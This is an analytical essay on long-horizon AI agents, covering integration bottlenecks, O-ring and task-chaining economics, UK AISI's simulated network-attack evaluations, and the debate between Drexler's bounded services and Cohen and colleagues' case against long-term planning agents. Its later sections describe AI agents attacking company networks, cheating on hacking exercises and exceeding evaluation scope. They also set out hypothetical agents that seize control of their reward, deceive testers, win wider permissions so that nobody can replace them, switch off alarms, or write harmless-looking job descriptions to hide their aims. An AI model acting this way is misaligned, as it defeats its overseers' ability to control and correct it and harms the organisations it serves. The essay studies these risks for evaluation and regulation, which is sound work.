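Integration can be a small part of the work but a large part of the span. In a bigger project, choosing and dividing the work might take two hours, eight delegated tasks might take four hours each and run side by side, and combining the results might take three hours. The work is then 37 hours and the span is nine. Integration, which includes the choosing and dividing as well as the combining, accounts for 14% of the work but 56% of the span. If agents cut each delegated task to half an hour, the span falls to 5.5 hours, five of which are integration. Many researchers may be in a similar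 position. In October, OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day, and more than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens its agents produced. Tokens are a poor measure of planning, though, because an agent needs one sentence to recommend dropping an experiment and thousands of tokens to write the experiment's code.

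Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded the company whose product became Google Docs, argues in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (2025) that an AI that can do every task in a project may still be unable to do the project. This is compatible with Cotra's claim that long projects divide into shorter pieces. Eighty software tickets may be nearly independent once somebody has written them, but writing them well may be the hardest part of the project. A measure such as team time would include some of the effort of writing them, while a benchmark made of finished tickets leaves it out.

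*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes two properties that help explain why integration is hard to delegate. Work persistence concerns when an agent's responsibility ends. An agent that fixes a bug is finished when it delivers a tested patch, but the agent that wrote the data filter may have to return to it after a result elsewhere. Work openness is the extent to which the agent must find the relevant information and rules itself because nobody specified them beforehand. Integration tends to be high in both, and most benchmark tasks are low in at least one.

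In October, after releasing mathematical results from an internal model, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Fourteen other manuscripts needed revisions the same day. Mathematicians can trace which results rely on a false one, but in an ordinary research project the dependencies are often not written down.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents could do the individual tasks and still fail at the whole project, as Newman's argument predicts. However, two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to convince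 when someone else has approached their question differently.

Models also appear to have shown weak judgment in METR's November tests. Besides the evaluations that its staff found useless, METR had models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people.

### The value of the tenth task

Peter Kirgis, in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless" because of what happens when tasks are chained. Four such tasks in a row would all succeed only 6% of the time. (This is too harsh if somebody can cheaply tell which attempts worked and repeat the others.)

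Economists have a model for projects in which one bad piece can ruin the rest. Michael Kremer presented it in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version, a project has *n* tasks, *q*ᵢ is the quality of task *i* on a scale from 0 to 1, and *B* is the value of a perfect result. Then

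output = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

The gain from improving one task is *B* times the product of the qualities of all the other tasks. Good work on one task is therefore worth more when the other tasks also go well. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together.

If a perfect project is worth $100,000 and one person does each of its ten tasks at 90% quality, the expected output is worth 0.9^10 × $100,000, or about $34,900. Raising the quality of the tenth task by one percentage point adds $387. If a machine does the first nine tasks at 99% quality instead, the same improvement adds $914, more than twice as much. If the machine does them at 80%, the improvement adds only $134.

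In a decomposable project, the outputs of the tasks would add instead of multiply. With ten separate tasks worth $10,000 each, a one-percentage-point improvement in the tenth is worth $100 however well the machine does the others. This gives the distinction between a project and a bundle of tasks an economic meaning that doesn't depend on the order of the tasks. The outputs of ten tasks that people could do simultaneously may still multiply if a failure in any one makes the whole product useless.

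In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb added time to the model. A worker who no longer does some tasks can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Suppose the person in the example has ten hours, and the quality shortfall on a task is 10% after one hour, 5% after two and 1% after ten. The table shows how good the machine has to be for automating one more task to be worthwhile, ignoring wages and the price of the machine.

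| Tasks the person still does | Hours on each | Quality of each | Machine quality needed to automate one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 2 | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 5 | 98% | 97% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% | 99% |

In a job of ten tasks, the first is worth automating even if the machine does it noticeably worse than the person, because the person can then spend more time on the other nine and do them better. By the last task, the machine has to match a person who can spend the whole day on it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that one cannot assess automation task by task, because automating one task changes the return on automating the others. Partial automation can also raise the income of the workers who remain.

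If integration is the tenth task, the model gives a reason why researchers could become more valuable while agents take over most of their work. OpenAI makes the related prediction that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. But the model assumes that bad pieces are not redone. If each piece can be checked reliably, agents can redo the failures, and an agent that is right 80% of the time may be good enough.

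### Steps that interrupt a chain

In Kremer's formula, the human task's position in the sequence makes no difference. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that it matters a great deal. They treat production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step with or without AI, or AI can do several adjacent steps as a chain, without a person handling the results in between.

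A simplified version shows why adjacency helps. Suppose AI gets each step right with probability *q*, a person checks only the end of a chain, and AI repeats the whole chain if the check fails. A chain of *k* steps then needs an average of

checks = 1 / *q*^*k*.

If each automated step is 95% accurate, five in a row need about 1.3 checks on average. If a person has to do other steps between them, each automated step needs its own check, and the average total rises to about 5.3. The person then checks about four times as often for the same amount of automated work.

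This can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose a person does only the sixth of ten steps and AI does the rest. The five steps before it and the four after it form two chains, which need 2.5 checks in total. If AI also does the sixth step, but with only 80% accuracy, the single chain of ten needs about 2.0 checks, and the person no longer has to do the step. Demirer and colleagues also report evidence from real occupations that steps done by AI tend to be next to one another, and that jobs use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. Part of this pattern may arise because adjacent steps resemble each other.

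The calculation assumes that a check at the end catches every error and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. Both assumptions are doubtful in research. A person who sees only the two-point gain from the data filter may never find out that one model had half as much text.

Integration work in research often falls between other tasks and interrupts the chain of work. An agent that could reliably notice the missing text and adjust the training would save more than the few minutes a person spends on that decision, because it could go from the filter to the finished comparison without stopping.

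### Whether agents can learn to integrate

These models don't require a person to do the tenth task. Choosing, dividing and judging are tasks too, and a company can train an AI on them. Moonshot trained the coordinator of Kimi K2.5 to divide searches among sub-agents, and the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem divided most of the proof themselves, though a person occasionally set priorities. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken pipeline, and involving an engineer only at the end, to decide whether to deploy the fix.

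Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, expects models to absorb the harnesses that startups are now building in about 12 months, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. Models would then handle some integration work, such as passing on context, but harnesses don't choose which research questions are worth asking.

OpenAI also shows signs of change. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgment and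 "AI slop".

Training models to join tasks together may be slower than training them to code, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately, and it can take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Developers could train models on past projects whose outcomes are known, though a model may already have read about those outcomes.

An experiment could measure integration separately. An expert divides a set of projects into tasks, and agents attempt each task alone, with all the context it needs. Other copies of the same agents receive only the goal of each project. If the failures are independent, the quality of integration is roughly

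*q*(integration) = success rate on whole projects / product of the success rates on the separate tasks.

If agents complete each of ten separate tasks 95% of the time, the product of those rates is about 60%. If they also completed about 60% of whole projects, integration would cause almost no additional failures. If they completed only 20%, the quality of integration would be 20/60, or one third, and doing better on the separate tasks could not raise success on whole projects much above 33%. Expert reviewers would have to judge the results without knowing whether agents or people had produced them, which would also address the main doubt about the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The experimenters could change one piece halfway through, as when the filter removes half the data, and record whether the agents adjust the others.

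The companies could learn from records they already have. OpenAI could report whether interventions become rarer on tasks of the same length, with the mix of tasks held fixed. It could also sort interventions by content. If researchers mostly supply facts they forgot to mention, better notes would prevent many of the interruptions. If they mostly change the plan after seeing a result, the agents still lack the judgment that the original authors found missing in the two research projects.

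## A simulated network attack, and two proposals about long-range planning

Governments test AI agents on long tasks partly to find out how much damage the agents could do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network for this purpose and measures how far an agent gets in attacking it without human help. The attack is a long chain of dependent steps. But an agent can do harm without a long chain, and can complete one without planning far ahead, so safety tests and laws have to measure the right kind of length.

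### Thirty-two steps through a company network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the exercise, called The Last Ones. The agent starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 computers, divided into four separate parts, and needs 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours, or a little under 40 minutes per step.

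In older hacking exercises, an agent gets a point if it finds a string of text hidden on a server. This is easy to grade, but an agent that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that makes no progress. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that evaluators can instead divide a task into checkpoints and record how many the agent passes. For The Last Ones, AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reach the end. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

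| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Best US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The figures for Kimi K3 and the best US models come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

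If every step were equally likely to stop an agent, a model that finishes 30% of the time would get each step right about 96% of the time and complete 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22. Kimi K3 would average 12 on the same assumption but averaged 17. Ten attempts per model is a small sample, but the results suggest that a few hard steps, mostly well into the chain, stop most attempts. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 also fits this pattern. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

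Agents get further with larger token budgets. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports similar results on separate exercises. Models first solved about 8% of these after AISI raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose with the logarithm of the budget, as Jorgensen and colleagues also found, but older models levelled off sooner. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A safety rule based on a success rate therefore has to state a token budget too. Cost is unlikely to deter an attacker, since a full attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85.

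### What a chain adds to separate exercises

GPT-5.5 performed very differently on the two kinds of test. AISI has six separate exercises that would each take an expert more than eight hours, and the longest would take 12. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed a cap on tokens. But it completed The Last Ones in only three of ten attempts.

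The extra hours hardly explain this difference. On METR's curve, a fall from 95% success on ten-hour tasks to 30% on 20-hour tasks would require a β of about 5.5, but the value for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 0.6. The exercises may also test different skills, and a sample of six is small, but the chain itself probably causes part of the difference.

Suppose an agent can do 29 of 32 steps but can never do the other three. If the steps are separate exercises, it scores 91%, whichever three it can't do. If the steps form a chain, it stops at the first step it can't do, so if that is step 4, it completes only three. Suppose another agent can do every step but fails about one attempt in ten. It also scores about 90% on the separate exercises, but in the chain it can retry after each failure and reach the end. The chain therefore distinguishes an agent that lacks a skill from one that makes occasional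 mistakes.

The agent must also apply what it learned in one part of the network to another part, and turn back from dead ends. Ghanem says that separate exercises rarely require this, because they usually have simple networks, few false leads and little need to explore.

In a chain of steps, an early failure can also leave later skills untested. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the attempt didn't test its skill with the network's industrial equipment. A later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. AISI warns that an agent may stall either because it lacks the skill for one step or because it can't sustain a long effort. Evaluators could find out which by starting a fresh agent at the step where others stall. If it succeeds there but fails after working through the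 previous steps, the length of the run is the problem.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes something close to the first half of this test. One model built on the progress that a different model had already made on a system, which saved time and money. Much of the state evidently stays in the system under attack, where another agent can use it.

The number of steps an agent completes does not measure how far ahead it plans. AISI deliberately built a path into The Last Ones, so an agent might get through by finding the next opening, taking it and looking again. It would need many rounds of acting and reading the result, but it may never have to think more than a few steps ahead.

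### A harder network without a planted path

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the network took five months to build, and AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

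If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to resist attack for much longer.

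The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. This behavior is better evidence of planning than completing 32 steps along a planted path, although an agent can test hypotheses one at a time without a long plan.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results don't apply to the public versions. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. In The Last Ones, the agent also starts inside the network, faces no defensive software, and is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

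Leaving out the defenders matters particularly for planning depth. In a defended network, a careless action at step 5 might alert somebody who locks the agent out at step 20, so the agent has to consider at step 5 what a defender will later notice. Without defenders, far fewer actions have such delayed consequences. The exercises therefore show that agents can sustain long attacks, but they show little about how far ahead agents can plan against people who respond. AISI has said it wants to add active monitoring and real-time responses.

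### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could become extremely capable without any agent that pursues long-range goals. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. According to *AI services CAIS*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, a service "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". The page contrasts this with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

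Translating a book is a service by this definition, even if it takes vast knowledge of history and science, and so is a ten-year engineering project with a fixed result and budget. Drexler uses "long horizon" to mean a horizon with no end, and neither the amount of work nor the length of the chain of steps makes a task dangerous.

Drexler starts by describing AI research as a set of tasks, such as designing, training and testing a model. If AI automates these tasks, AI development can speed up without any system that rewrites itself. One of the tasks is building new services, so the existing services can build another whenever people need something new. The whole collection is then as general as a single very intelligent agent would be.

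Drexler thinks large projects do not require such an agent either, because they can be divided into parts. One service might propose designs for a bridge, another might test them, and a third might estimate their costs. A person would choose among the results. Drexler also expects competition to give people little reason to hand their strategic decisions to AI.

The case for safety is that a system with a bounded goal has much less to gain from power. Many theorists expect an agent with almost any large goal to seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. Drexler agrees that a wide range of goals lead to this behavior, but argues that others do not and that bounded goals are enough to provide every service people want.

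Teams of agents have built a compiler and proved theorems, which supports Drexler's view that large projects can be divided into bounded tasks. But researchers inside AI companies still do integration work, which is evidence that someone has to keep track of the whole project.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many purposes. The report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task. One model may now fill every role in a team, so a flaw in that model affects every service. A harness can still limit what each copy sees and does, which preserves part of the proposal. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's own update, describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services and applies the idea to language models.

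A separate problem for Drexler's model is that some people want an open-ended agent. A company can buy translation and accounting as services, but someone who only wants more money would gain most from an agent that keeps looking for ways to make it. The model may describe what the economy as a whole needs but not what each buyer will choose.

The most serious objection is that assembled services may behave like one planner. Suppose a company uses a coordinating program to increase its market share over five years. Every morning the program calls one service to forecast sales, another to list possible actions and a third to pick the action with the best expected result in year five. It saves the choice to a file and starts again the next day. No service runs for more than an hour or keeps any memory of the previous day, but the whole system chooses today's action for its effects five years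 later, as a single agent would. Similarly, each of MAKER's calls produced one move, and together they solved the whole puzzle.

Drexler answers that a system of many agents differs in structure from a single agent and need not maximise anything. That is true, but it shows only that people can assemble services safely. The five-year program shows that people can also assemble services into a planner. Drexler writes that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour "call for further study".

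### Cohen and colleagues' case against long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, take the opposite starting point. They argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which prefer one plan to another because they expect it to serve their goal better over a long period.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a reinforcement learning agent, which learns to get as much reward as possible, normally has to do what people want because people control the reward. A sufficiently capable agent could get more by taking control of the reward, and it would then have a reason to remove the people who might interfere. They extend this argument to other long-term planning agents, which they say have the same incentive to deceive people and escape their control, since people can obstruct almost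 any long-term goal.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent that plans beyond the test has a reason to behave well until people trust it. A test that gave it a real chance to escape might reveal more, but it would be dangerous to run. Since developers cannot show that such an agent is safe, they want strict controls on the resources needed to build one. They also call for mandatory reporting.

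A regulator would need to decide how long a "long" period is. Suppose that an agent earns one point per step for ordinary work and could earn two points per step if it seized control of its reward, but that seizing control takes 100 steps in which it earns nothing. Over *T* steps, it earns *T* points if it keeps working and 2 × (*T* − 100) if it takes control. Taking control pays only if

2 × (*T* − 100) > *T*, or *T* > 200.

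An agent that cares about only the next 150 steps therefore has no incentive to seize control. But a more capable agent might need only ten steps to do so, which would give it the incentive whenever *T* is above 20. The safe horizon shrinks as the agent becomes more capable, so a law that fixed the horizon at a month or a year could soon be out of date. The example leaves out the risk of getting caught, which would make the safe horizon longer.

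The example also separates the ability to work out an action's distant effects from caring about those effects. People may mean either one by planning far ahead. A chess program can calculate many moves ahead, but its goal ends with the game. Another agent might have a goal that extends over decades but be too weak a planner to pursue it. The danger that Cohen and colleagues describe requires an agent that can work out distant effects and cares about them.

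Drexler disputes the first step of their argument. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning do not seek reward and need not be agents. Reward changes a system during training, and the finished system may just have habits that earned reward then. If so, an agent trained on week-long coding jobs might have no goals beyond the end of the job. Nobody can yet identify such a system's goals well enough to settle this, and Cohen and colleagues intend their proposal for the period before anyone can.

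Controls on building models would also be hard to apply to the five-year program, because each of its services could be an ordinary model that no regulator would class as a long-term planning agent. A company could combine these models into such an agent with a few pages of code. To cover this case, the controls would have to apply to whole systems, including their stored notes and goals.

*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they can carry out autonomously, instead of by the computation used to train them. A regulator could count actions much more easily than measure planning depth, but the count is a poor substitute for planning depth. An agent can take 500 actions by always doing the next obvious thing, and a far-sighted agent might need to send only one email to start a plan that other people carry out.

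Drexler, like Cohen and colleagues, sees the danger in open-ended goals and not in capability alone. They differ on whether developers will voluntarily avoid agents with such goals. Drexler thinks these agents offer little that services don't, whereas Cohen and colleagues want the law to forbid the most capable ones.

### A deep plan, an unplanned chain and harm at scale

An agent with a deep plan might manage a company's computers perfectly for a year so that the staff give it wider permissions, then use those permissions to prevent anyone from replacing it. Counting completed steps would not reveal the plan, because each step looks like ordinary work. Evaluators would have to measure planning depth. They could let an agent choose between one point now and two points *k* steps later, and find the largest *k* at which it still waits. The agent would have to work out the later gain for itself.

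The result would depend on how much the agent values later rewards. Many reinforcement-learning methods multiply a reward's value by a discount γ for each step of delay. An agent that discounts in this way and sees the later gain will wait if

2 × γ^*k* > 1.

The agent waits for up to six steps with γ at 0.9, up to 68 at 0.99, and up to 692 at 0.999. A small change in training can therefore greatly extend how far ahead an agent's goals reach. The measurement has the weakness that Cohen and colleagues identify, since an agent with a very deep plan might deliberately choose the single point. It would be most useful on agents that cannot yet work out what it measures.

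Harm can also come from a long chain of steps that nobody planned. Suppose an agent has to repair a company's nightly backup. It lacks permission to read one folder, so it uses an administrator's password it finds in a settings file. The backup then fills the disk, so the agent deletes old records. That sets off an alarm, which the agent switches off. Each step solves the problem the last one created, and by the end the company has lost its old records and its alarm. A test of planning depth would not detect this problem, because the agent never looked more than one step ahead.

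AISI's tests have produced milder examples of agents exceeding their instructions. All five models in one study tried to get around the rules of hacking exercises, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In August, OpenAI reported 19 events in which agents went beyond the permitted scope of an AISI evaluation. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. Agents can do this without a long plan, because a forbidden action may be the next step that works.

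The number of steps an agent can complete alone is a useful warning because it limits how far an unplanned chain can go. Evaluators would also need to know how many steps the agent actually takes between independent checks. An agent that could take 500 steps but stops for a proper check after every ten is less likely to get far off course than one that takes 100 unchecked.

Finally, a system can do harm through large amounts of shallow work, such as sending fraudulent messages to a million people. Each message is a short task that doesn't depend on the others, so measuring planning depth or chain length would give no warning. Ghanem says that AISI's cyber team now does fewer studies of fraud and deceptive emails because the evidence for these risks is already good, not because the risks are small.

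A better measure for this kind of harm is one that the security company Irregular proposed for hacking exercises:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

If an attempt costs $2 and one in 50 works, each success costs $100. If the price of an attempt falls to ten cents, each success costs $5, even though the agent is no better at the task. Real prices differ by more than this factor of 20. On exercises that both models solved every time, AISI calculates that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

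A low success rate is also less reassuring when attempts are cheap. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only once in ten attempts, but an attacker with 1,000 equally weak targets could expect about 100 successes. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 10,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million. So long chains can also become work at scale once agents complete them cheaply enough.

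### Short tasks and the system that assigns them

Keeping tasks short and checkable reduces some of these risks. A worker that sees one small job and then loses its memory has little chance to carry out a year-long plan. A check after each job can stop an unplanned chain early, as long as the checker looks at effects outside the job. In the backup example, a checker who asked only whether the backup now worked would have approved everything the agent did.

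The long-range plan still exists, though, in whatever chooses the next task. People could read that plan in MAKER's prompts and in the Fermat agents' shared graph. Moonshot's coordinator for Kimi K2.5 is more worrying, because Moonshot trained only the coordinator and rewarded it for the final answer. That is reasonable for a web search that ends within hours. If a company trained a coordinator this way on results that took months to arrive, any incentive to plan that far ahead would be in the coordinator, and its workers could still pass every safety test.

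Capability can also come from combining a model with tools. Anthropic's *Cyber toolkits* reports that language models completed multi-stage attacks in nine of ten simulated networks when they had a toolkit called Incalmo. Testing a model without the toolkit could underestimate what an attacker can do.

Moving the plan into one place can make oversight easier if people read it. The compiler project averaged about 140 agent sessions a day. At three minutes per job description, one person could have read them all in about seven hours a day, but could not have read all the code. Reading the descriptions works as oversight only if they are honest and complete, and a coordinator with something to hide would have a reason to make each job look harmless.

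Short tasks don't prevent harm at scale, and they may make it easier. Cheap, reliable, bounded services are useful for running a large fraud, and a person can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. No single task contains enough evidence to reveal this, so a provider has to look for patterns across many requests and accounts.

Evaluators could test how much of the risk has moved by giving the points test to a whole system, including its coordinator, files and sub-agents, and then to each part separately. If every worker takes the single point but the system waits 500 steps for two points, the system plans much further ahead than any of its workers. A safety rule that covers only the workers would not apply to that longer-range planning.
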